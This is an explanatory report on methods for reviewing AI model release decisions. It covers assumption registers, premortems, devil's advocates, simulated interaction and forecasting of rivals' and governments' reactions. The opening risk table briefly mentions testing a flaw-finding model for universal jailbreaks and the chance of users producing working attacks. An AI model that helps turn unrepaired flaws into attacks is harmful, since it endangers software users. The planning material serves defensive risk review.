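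| The firms promptly report the flaws they find to the software's makers | Asserted: the plan relies on goodwill | A firm uses the model heavily but reports almost nothing | Have the developer's own staff search the most widely used software |
| Makers fix the worst flaws, and customers install the fixes, within 60 days | Asserted: the developer has not asked any maker | On day 30, half of the worst flaws still have no fix | Write customer contracts that allow a later general release |
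| No rival releases a comparable model within the 60 days | Unknown: rivals keep their schedules secret | A rival begins recruiting testers for a similar model | Agree with makers which repairs to rush if time runs short |
| No government obstructs the general release | Contradicted: the US government stopped Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch | Officials ask who has access, or request a delay | Build the means to suspend access by country and nationality |
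| The public version does not help people write attacks | Tested for universal jailbreaks only | Someone uses it to produce a working attack on an unrepaired flaw | Keep a weaker model ready to take over all cybersecurity requests |

The developer also assumes that all 50 firms will accept its invitation, but the register leaves this out because the plan could go ahead with 40.

The repair deadline deserves the most attention. The plan will fail if the repairs come too late, and the developer has no evidence that 60 days are enough. An obvious shaping action is to consult the makers of the most widely used software before the trial starts, and perhaps to lend them engineers. The developer could also drop the fixed date and release the model once a certain share of the worst flaws have been fixed. The reviewers would then have to add to the register the assumption that makers will work as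 fast as they can, because a maker that dislikes the model could delay its release by repairing slowly.

"Contradicted" seems justified for the assumption about governments, because the intervention shows that a government can take part in testing a model and still stop its release. One intervention does not make another likely, however. The hedge would help if an order covered only foreign users, but not if officials wanted the whole model withdrawn.

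Some of the signposts are weak. A firm that reports few flaws may have found few, or it may be keeping others for its clients. The developer can tell which by searching some of the same software itself, so that hedge also makes the signpost more reliable.

### Do structured techniques improve judgment?

The key assumptions check is a structured analytic technique, which means it breaks reasoning into explicit steps so that other people can examine it. US intelligence agencies began using these techniques much more after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Governments still promote similar methods. In April 2026, a notice for the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* recommended that civilian as well as military readers use its techniques to challenge plans and assumptions.

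Critics object that the intelligence agencies adopted the techniques without finding out whether they work. Richards Heuer, a leading advocate of the techniques, acknowledged in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them systematically. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods in 2014 and found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis.

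The few experiments Artner and colleagues found had mixed results. In a study from 2000, testing hypotheses in a structured way made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation, a US research organisation, tested a technique in which analysts compare rival explanations and look for evidence against each. It reduced participants' tendency to favour what they already believed, but only among those who had not worked in intelligence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which people made less accurate predictions after developing scenarios. None of these experiments tested a key assumptions check on its own.

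Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence documents. The largest group was 29 long CIA assessments, only six of which explicitly used a structured technique. Most of the others gave a single outcome and assumed that present conditions or trends would continue. Documents that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes, and the few with an assumptions check were particularly clear about which statements were assumptions and which were judgments.

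In one CIA assessment, analysts examined four assumptions beneath a widely shared view. For each assumption, they gave the evidence for and against it, the gaps in that evidence, and what would follow if it was wrong. Artner and colleagues thought this helped the analysts see what might change, but doubted it would suit a senior official who wanted a single forecast. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the documents they compared proved accurate. Analysts who choose such a technique may already be more open to alternatives, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the technique contributed.

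Analysts most often complained that the techniques take too long, especially when a report is due quickly. Defenders reply that using them early can save time later in editing and reaching agreement with colleagues. Other critics say the techniques leave out expert intuition or become box-ticking.

Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson defended the techniques on the ground of face validity, arguing that a technique has some claim to be valid if it addresses a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed. This argument is weak because a technique can appear to succeed merely by making people feel thorough. Defenders make a stronger argument when they criticise the experiments, which generally tested individuals, although agencies use the techniques mostly in groups. They also point out that Tetlock measured the accuracy of predictions, whereas agencies use scenarios to prepare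 officials for several possible futures.

An assumption register likewise has a different purpose from a forecast, since people write it to improve a plan. The closest test of whether it does so would compare groups that review the same plan with and without a register. Janssen's proposed exercise with boards would make this comparison, but he would measure only which assumptions the boards notice and what conditions they attach to approval. Researchers would also have to follow what happens afterwards to find out whether boards make better decisions with a register.

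## Do premortems and appointed critics find what planners miss?

An assumption register contains only what somebody was willing to write down. A team member may know of a serious weakness in a plan and keep quiet because the plan is popular or its sponsor is in the room. In a premortem, the leader tells the participants that the plan has already failed, and they write down why. An organisation can instead appoint a critic, or devil's advocate, to argue against the plan. Psychologists have tested both methods, mostly in short experiments and often on students.

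### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem because he thought too many people were reluctant to voice reservations during planning. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session. The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a training handout adapted from an earlier book of his, sets aside about an hour and adds some detail. Together they give six steps:

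1. The team learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. In the handout, the leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball and sees a complete, embarrassing disaster, but not its cause.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure. They include the kind they would normally leave out to avoid giving offence.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
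5. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The handout advises dealing with the two or three greatest concerns first and holding another meeting about the rest.
6. The team rereads the list every three or four months to catch problems as they emerge.

Klein argues that people who wonder what might go wrong still assume the plan will work, which limits what they look for. Telling them to imagine that the plan has already failed removes that assumption. It also makes criticism easier, because someone who names a flaw is doing what the leader asked.

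In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing algorithms for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another premortem, a participant suggested that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because a government agency revised its policies. Klein picked these cases to recommend his method, and he doesn't say how many sessions produced nothing useful.

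The algorithm case suggests that a premortem works largely by drawing out what participants already know. If OpenAI's managers had asked their staff in July 2025 to imagine that removing GPT-4o had been a disaster, someone might well have remembered the system card's warning about emotional reliance. Anthropic apparently had no specific warning of the export control directive, so a premortem would have raised the possibility only if someone had guessed it.

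### More reasons, but are they better?

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may have been good or silly. Klein cites the experiment in support of his method, but he writes that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that this misdescribes the result.

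Others have repeated the stronger version of the claim. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide by an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, cites Klein's article as showing that premortems increase the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

Even the premortem's higher count of reasons depends on the method it is compared with. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining the worst case. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two methods, although the kinds of reasons did. In a further experiment with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Imagining the worst case already directs attention to failure, so it is harder to outperform than an open question about what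 may happen.

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), who randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to review the same plan, identify risks and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

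A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. The panel similarly scored the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at finding the risks that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario.

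That last comparison matters most for a decision review because it checks the teams' lists against something that actually went wrong. But it covers one engineering project, and 101 people make at most 25 teams. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), a dissertation on the same comparison, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests. The source of the advantage is also uncertain. A premortem combines the assumption of failure with a period of writing alone, and *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott) cites earlier research showing that people produce fewer distinct ideas when they brainstorm in groups than when they do it individually. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as is usual, some of the premortem's benefit may have come from having people write alone.

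EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. The premortems took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total. In projects that went on to compile a full risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from the premortem. The rest came from later reviews that went through each project activity by activity.

This percentage is weak evidence of how the premortem compares with other methods, because the premortem came first and could pick up the obvious risks. The contractors were also judging a technique they had used for almost eight years, and there was no comparison group. More usefully, the later reviews found serious and minor risks in roughly the same proportions as the premortems had. A team that stops after the premortem can therefore expect to miss some serious risks as well as minor ones.

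### Confidence and action

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested whether a premortem makes people less confident in a plan. As Collins describes it, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. All the students then thought of solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

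Losing confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so we cannot tell whether the students' confidence became more accurate. They may have regained confidence because they fixed the plan, or because discussing its faults made them feel better.

Keysor and colleagues found a similar loss of confidence among 53 students who considered a plan for a possible security breach at their university. The plan gave users five days to change their passwords. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, and the difference was large by the usual statistical convention. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

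In *Problems with Premortems*, a larger set of experiments, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer studied 2,345 people who predicted basketball results (937), predicted fantasy football results (708), pursued a health goal (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, the others imagined a good outcome or one that the researchers left open, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it had an unwelcome side effect, which was that people blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results.

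These participants were thinking about their own performance. A team reviewing a release has more reason to consider outside causes, because rivals and governments are beyond its control and may well make the plan fail. But someone might write "the government stopped the release" and the team might assume it could have done nothing about it. To avoid this, the leader can ask what the team did, or failed to do, that allowed each outside event to ruin the plan. In the Fable 5 case, one answer would have been that Anthropic and the government had never agreed on how to judge the severity of a jailbreak.

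Teams do not always act on what they find in a premortem. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, on a year-long project. On average, the teams listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few of the teams simplified their games.

*The Premortem* (Adam Smith, Esq., 2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who guessed that a premortem generally won't cause people to abandon a plan they are about to adopt, but will lead to changes that everybody recognises as beneficial. He recommended the method as a way to improve plans with little effort. A method that rarely leads people to abandon a plan has a serious limitation for decision reviews, because the right conclusion is sometimes to drop the plan.

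### Appointed critics

A devil's advocate's job is to attack the plan, whatever they privately think of it. Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on the technique in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

Researchers often compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions and the two sides debate. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research groups did better with either technique than with expert advice and no organised conflict. Devil's advocacy may be the better choice for reviewers who are mainly interested in assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave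 25 groups a complex planning task and found that those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

Criticism can also make a decision harder to carry out. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers. Groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members accepted the decisions less readily. This would be a problem for an AI developer if the people who lost the argument then had to run the release.

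### Why sincere dissent works better

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned disagreement has the same benefits as sincere disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an extract from her book published by Spirituality & Health, describes how she separated the effect of sincerity from that of the arguments' quality. Participants considered a compensation case and exchanged views with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Each participant learned that two others also favoured low compensation. In some groups, another person, B, argued for a high award. B always made the same arguments, but some participants believed B was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

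The participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted these and sorted them into the person's own ideas and paraphrases of what others had said. In an early comparison of this kind, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held.

People may have discounted the devil's advocate because they did not know what that person really believed. To test this, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who held the assigned position, one who disagreed with it, and one who did not reveal a view. This time the study measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter had a better effect than all three advocates, including the one known to believe the arguments.

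Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that someone who truly disagrees stimulates others to think, whereas they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. This seems plausible. A sincere opponent may or may not be persuaded, so the others have to find out which of their reasons are good. They know that a devil's advocate will stop objecting when the exercise ends, and they can feel open-minded just for sitting through it. But this does not fully explain why the advocate who actually held the assigned view also did worse. Perhaps the assignment itself makes people treat the objections as a performance.

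*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports the same ranking among 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, who were placed in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start were less inclined to look only for information supporting their favoured option. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias less. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) also found that real disagreement reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did, and that the bias was stronger in groups with a directive leader.

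### When the dissenter is wrong

Real dissenters may also help by getting group members to share what they know. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 135 groups of three, who had to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member's partial information pointed to an inferior candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

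| How the group started | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members favoured the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of one group that agreed chose as soon as they found that their preferences matched, without discussing any information.

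Studies disagree on this point. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus expected divided groups to do better on the same sort of problem, but divided groups chose correctly 12% of the time and united groups 24%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier researchers did not reliably produce the disagreement they intended. Their own result is more convincing because they controlled members' initial preferences. However, their task had a correct answer, and the members together already had the information needed to find it. In a release decision, another company or a government department may hold some of that information.

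### Choosing the critics

These findings suggest that an organisation should look for people who already disagree with a plan before it assigns anyone to argue against it. It can ask potential reviewers privately, before any meeting, whether they would approve the plan and what they expect to happen. In the hypothetical release of the flaw-finding model, the developer might discover that one of its engineers once maintained a widely used program and thinks 60 days is far too short. She should be on the review even if 60 days turns out to be enough, because the other reviewers will have to explain where that figure came from.

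Private answers also protect the review from a forceful leader. In Klein's procedure, the project manager is the first to read out a reason for the imagined failure. This could sway the others, but a manager who names a flaw in their own plan may make it easier for everyone else to do the same.

Reviewers also need different information from one another. If everyone on the panel works on model safety, they may disagree strongly about jailbreaks and never mention export law. EFCOG recommends adding "wild card" members to a premortem, experienced people with no direct connection to the project. However, according to the National Weather Service handout, red teams of outsiders seldom meet repeatedly because of the expense. The handout also repeats Klein's claim that a premortem is more effective than a red team, but cites no experiment comparing them.

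An organisation can use premortems and appointed critics together. Miller, who led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, used premortems in about two dozen reviews. He and his co-authors report that the team and its sponsors learned something new every time. However, they favour the method, and learning something new is a weak test of its value.

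If nobody disagrees with a plan, an assigned critic is still better than none. Having both real and assigned dissent may also help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action when their members disagreed at the start and they also had a devil's advocate. This combination would suit a decision on whether to continue a troubled release when the people in charge have already defended it in public.

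De Dreu and Weingart conclude that the benefit of disagreement quickly disappears as conflict intensifies. Even a sincere reviewer may make everyone else stop listening if they have a long-standing grievance against the project's leader.

### Language models as critics

A developer can also tell a language model that the release has failed and ask it to explain why. Mitchell and her colleagues counted reasons, but that count would be a poor measure of this method's value because a model can produce a hundred on request. A useful test would report the share of objections that experts consider worth acting on when they don't know whether a person or a model wrote them, and the share that are false or irrelevant to the plan. Spurious objections do harm even when they are easy to dismiss, since a reviewer who has just read 40 of them may skim past an objection that matters.

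The plans in such a test also have to be recent. If a model's training data include reports of how a release turned out, the model can repeat the outcome without having predicted it.

Nemeth's results are a reason to be cautious about relying on a model alone. A model instructed to object resembles an assigned critic, and people may discount its arguments in the same way, however good they are. But nobody risks their career over an objection that a model wrote, so a team could use one to raise an awkward subject and then ask whether anyone in the room agrees with the objection.

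### Do the decisions turn out better?

Researchers usually measured confidence, the number of reasons or the rated quality of ideas. These can be measured within an hour or two, whereas a plan's success may take years to judge. The hidden-profile experiment came closer to measuring success because it had a correct choice, but it tested natural disagreement and used no premortem or appointed critic.

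The most direct evidence that premortems improve performance comes from a study of 52 army cadets, who worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used a short premortem in half of the exercises and a standard military procedure for checking plans in the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise.

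This result is encouraging, but a rival or a government might change its behaviour in response to a team's plan, and a field exercise doesn't. None of these experiments checked whether a premortem or an appointed critic helped people foresee such a response correctly. The case for holding a premortem before a release is mainly that it takes only between an hour and half a day of the team's time and offers a chance of hearing what a silent colleague knows. It doesn't give the team a forecast of what outsiders will do.

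## How well can the reactions of rivals, governments and users be predicted?

A premortem may raise the possibility that a rival will skip its safety tests in response to a release. To decide how much this should count against the release, reviewers have to estimate how much more likely the release makes it, because the rival might skip its tests anyway. The baseline is the no-action alternative:

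*cost of a reaction = (probability with the action − probability without it) × harm if the reaction happens*

Suppose a release would have a net benefit of 50 units if nobody reacted to it. It raises the chance that a rival skips its tests from 30% to 50%, and skipping them would do 200 units of harm. The expected harm from this reaction is 0.2 × 200 = 40, which leaves a net benefit of 10. If the reviewers attribute the full 50% to the release, they will calculate an expected harm of 100 and a net loss of 50, and reject a worthwhile release because of a risk that mostly existed already.

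The estimate has to be quite precise. This release breaks even if it raises the probability by 25 percentage points, so the reviewers need to tell a rise of 20 points from a rise of 30.

The harm may change as well as the probability. If the rival would skip more tests after the release than without it, the reviewers should multiply probability by harm in each case, then subtract the result without the release from the result with it. If the harm is 220 with the release and 200 without it, the reaction adds 0.5 × 220 − 0.3 × 200 = 50 to the expected harm, which leaves the release with a net value of zero. Welcome reactions, such as a rival copying a safeguard, count in the release's favour.

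### Acting out the conflict

In 1999 the New Zealand government split what remained of its state electricity generator into three companies. To predict how the new market would behave, Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They behaved so differently from how they expected the real market to behave that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later said that the simulations "had already foretold the future", and that ignoring them had been expensive.

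Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story to introduce the first of his experiments on predicting what people in a conflict will decide. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then in Wellington, compared three methods. The one closest to Contact's exercise is now called simulated interaction, in which people act out the roles of the parties and the outcome they reach is the forecast. It works as follows:

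1. The researcher writes a short, neutral description of the conflict, a description of each party's role and a list of possible decisions.
2. Each participant reads one role, adopts it for the whole session, and then reads about the conflict.
3. Participants form groups with one person in each role. They meet, bargain and improvise until they reach a decision or run out of time.
4. They record which decision on the list matches theirs. If time ran out, they record the one they think they would have reached.
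5. Each group's decision counts as one forecast.

One of the conflicts was a pay dispute between nurses and hospital managers. Each group of players had two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. If the two sides had not agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator. Most of the players were students, and a session typically took an hour or less. Green used no actors, and the only props were name badges.

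He gave the same descriptions and lists to other students, who chose the decision they thought most likely. He also sent them to 558 addresses of people he took to be experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Only 21 took part, and they spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

### Looking for similar cases

People also predict reactions by recalling a similar case, but they tend to stop at the first one that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of an American agency that approved an oil refinery in Maine because a similar port in Wales, Milford Haven, appeared safe. The Welsh port had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. A tanker ran aground near it in 1996 and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

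Their method, structured analogies, makes the search for similar cases more thorough. An administrator describes the situation and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible before considering how similar they are. The expert then notes similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present conflict. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance. In the experiment, the rule was to choose the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

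The rule matters because experts' predictions sometimes contradict the outcomes of their own analogies. In the 22 cases where this happened, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

### What the experiments found

The main comparison covers eight real conflicts, with names and other details disguised where necessary. The results for three of the methods come from *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). The column for structured analogies comes from Green and Armstrong's experiment on the same conflicts.

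| Conflict | Random choice | Students' unaided judgment | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 27% | 29% |
| American football players threaten to strike | 25% | 13% | 29% | 57% | 60% |
| A manufacturer offers to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 50% | 75% |
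| A telephone company makes a hostile bid for another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| Managers disagree over investing in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 38% | 59% |
| An employee disputes the grading of her job | 25% | 35% | 43% | 36% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| **Average share correct** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **46%** | **62%** |

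Simulated interaction did better than the game theorists and the unaided students in every conflict. An earlier working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), reported 32% accuracy for the students, based on slightly more forecasts. Few people expect these results. Green asked 77 people, many of them academics and students, to guess the methods' accuracy, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction.

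Combining forecasts helped even more. The role-playing groups' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast. A developer should therefore run the simulation several times with different people. Green estimated that ten simulations would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 for writing the description.

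Game theorists with more than five years' experience predicted no better than those with less. In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, experts who relied on unaided judgment did little better than novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

With structured analogies, forecasts from experts who thought of at least two similar cases were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. The figure rose to 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, though this is based on only 23 forecasts. Someone who can think of only one similar case, such as Claude Fable 5, may therefore be poor at predicting how a government will respond to a release.

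### How far to trust the results

Eight conflicts is a small sample, although over 100 groups acted them out. If the two methods were equally accurate, simulated interaction would beat the game theorists in all eight only about once in 256 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result may not hold for other kinds of conflict, because Green chose cases on which information was readily available, and none was about AI.

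The choice of cases also changed. The first study had a sixth conflict, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a harmful product. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for excluding this case because the consumers, the other party, were absent, so nobody interacted. The reason is sensible, and he had already written that role-playing suits conflicts with interaction, but he applied it to this case after seeing the results. Even with the case included, role-players averaged 64% in the first study and game theorists 37%.

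The excluded case may matter for predicting users. The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Green cites, argues that people behave much more like the self-interested actors of economic theory in anonymous markets than in face-to-face bargaining. If so, a developer may be able to predict how millions of customers will respond to a price rise without role-playing. Simulated interaction seems better suited to predicting negotiations among a few executives and officials, such as those between Anthropic and the White House in June 2026.

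Participants chose from a list that contained the right answer, and for six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote that list after the conflict was over. A developer has to write its list before anyone reacts, and may leave out the reaction that ruins its plan. If Anthropic had written such a list before launching Fable 5, it might have included a request to delay the launch and a public rebuke, but not an export control directive. Green himself called for more tests on conflicts that are still unresolved.

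The researchers also favoured the method. Scott Armstrong had collected much of the role-playing data for the first study. With the editor's permission, he assured Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong acknowledged that the experimenters had a prior hypothesis, and suggested that someone who believed in game theory repeat or extend the work. However, he thought the design favoured game theory, because the theorists were volunteers who wanted to look good, while many of the students took part only because they were in class that day.

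Green's experiments may also underrate game theory as a method. He found no evidence that the theorists built formal models, so the experiments tested the judgment of people who know game theory. A fairer test would require the theorists to write down a model and use its prediction.

In his 2005 study, Green repeated the comparison with three new conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. Simulated interaction was right 63% of the time, game theorists 39% and unaided students 33%. This makes it less likely that the first results were a fluke, but Green ran both studies. A replication by someone without a stake in the method would be more persuasive, especially if the forecasts were recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

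Structured analogies depend heavily on which cases people choose. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to what they called the global warming alarm movement. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's website, called the general approach appealing and the execution disturbingly flawed. Calling something an alarm encourages people to recall false alarms. Similarly, a developer that asks experts for "cases of government overreach" will learn little about how often governments don't intervene in a release.

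### From an outcome to a change in probability

Green asked what the parties would decide. Reviewers of a release need to know how much the release changes what others decide, so they would have to run two versions of the simulation. In the hypothetical release to 50 security firms, half the groups would act out a meeting at the rival company after the announcement, and the other half the same meeting with no announcement. Reviewers would estimate the release's effect from the difference in how often the rival launches early.

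The developer would need about 90 groups for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% at the usual level of statistical significance. With six players per group, as in Green's first study, that is over 1,000 people in total. Ten groups per version would reveal only very large effects.

Also, if four groups in ten have the rival launch early, the real chance of an early launch isn't necessarily 40%. The experiments tested whether groups chose the right outcome, but not whether outcomes chosen by 40% of groups happen 40% of the time.

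But even a rough figure can be useful. Armstrong describes a dispute between a publisher and a forecasting institute over journal royalties. The estimated chance that the contract would end was 12% from people using unaided judgment and 42% from role-playing. Both figures made agreement more likely than not, but the higher one was a much stronger reason to prepare for losing the contract. The contract did end, though one case cannot show which probability was right.

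### The forecasts for GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of the launch. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release intensifies racing between developers, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward more advanced AI.

OpenAI recruited forecasters for their record in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, publicity or method of selling access would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce the risk, including delaying the launch by a further six months and making it quieter than that of GPT-3, an earlier model.

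This was a better question than whether rivals would race, because it concerned the difference OpenAI's choices would make. OpenAI also analysed GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the model would most likely have an effect by increasing demand for competing products in other countries.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, training had finished in August 2022, and the company had been testing and improving the model since then. The company gave concern about acceleration as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch, but it didn't explain why it had decided against six more months or say whether the forecasts had affected the date.

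OpenAI said it had learned from recent releases that a quiet launch has a limited effect when a model offers new capabilities that are easy to use. It named no release, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI presented it modestly as a research preview in November 2022 and it became very popular.

The technical report gives no probabilities, does not name the indicators, and omits the number of forecasters. Readers therefore cannot score the forecasts from it, and it does not mention OpenAI scoring them. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental".

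If OpenAI had published the numbers, others could have scored them with the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that occurs scores 0.04, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

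Developers can score forecasts only for the option they choose. Nobody can observe what rivals would have done if GPT-4 had come out six months later, so forecasts for that case cannot be checked. Over many releases, though, developers can build up a record of scored forecasts, and a good record would give some reason to trust the same forecasters about the options not taken.

The wording of such questions can also mislead forecasters. Suppose a developer asks how likely a rival is to skip its tests if the developer delays its own launch. The forecasters may assume that a delay would mean the developer had found a serious fault, and that the rival would see an opening. Their answer then mixes the effect of the delay with the effect of its likely cause. To separate the two, the developer can tell them to assume that it chose the launch date for a reason unrelated to the model or to any rival.

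### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people playing governments or companies talk through an invented situation. A facilitator introduces events and usually decides the result of each move. The method is attractive for questions about AI competition because there are few real precedents.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using such exercises to test costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. For instance, a developer that publicly promised to submit its models to outside tests would lose credibility if it released one untested. In an exercise, the developer could find out whether the people playing its rivals notice the promise, believe it or read it as an attempt to slow them down.

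Rivals may not believe a laboratory's warning about a risk. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* mathematically analyses two competing laboratories that each have private evidence about a risk. Each decides whether to share its evidence and whether to pay for a safety project. In the model, even compelling warnings can fail because the recipient suspects exaggeration and both laboratories fear losing their place in the race. The model shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. An exercise with experienced players could show whether they recognise the problem and what kind of evidence they would accept.

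The results of such exercises should not be turned into probabilities. If three exercises out of ten end with an export ban, the 30% reflects the choices of those players and facilitators, not the chance of a real ban. Each session follows a single path, so if the person playing the government blocks a release in the second round, nobody learns how the rival would have responded in the fifth had it gone ahead. The organisers choose the starting situation, often one that will produce an interesting discussion. The facilitator's beliefs also affect the outcome, since he or she may decide whether an attack succeeds or a law passes.

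Simulated interaction is also a game, but it is designed differently from a tabletop exercise. Green's groups worked independently on the same narrow question, mostly without a referee, and he compared their answers with what really happened. Organisers of a tabletop exercise could do the same, but they would lose much of the freedom that makes it useful for discovering reactions nobody had thought of. A developer could first run an exercise to find possible reactions, then ask forecasters or role-playing groups how likely each one is.

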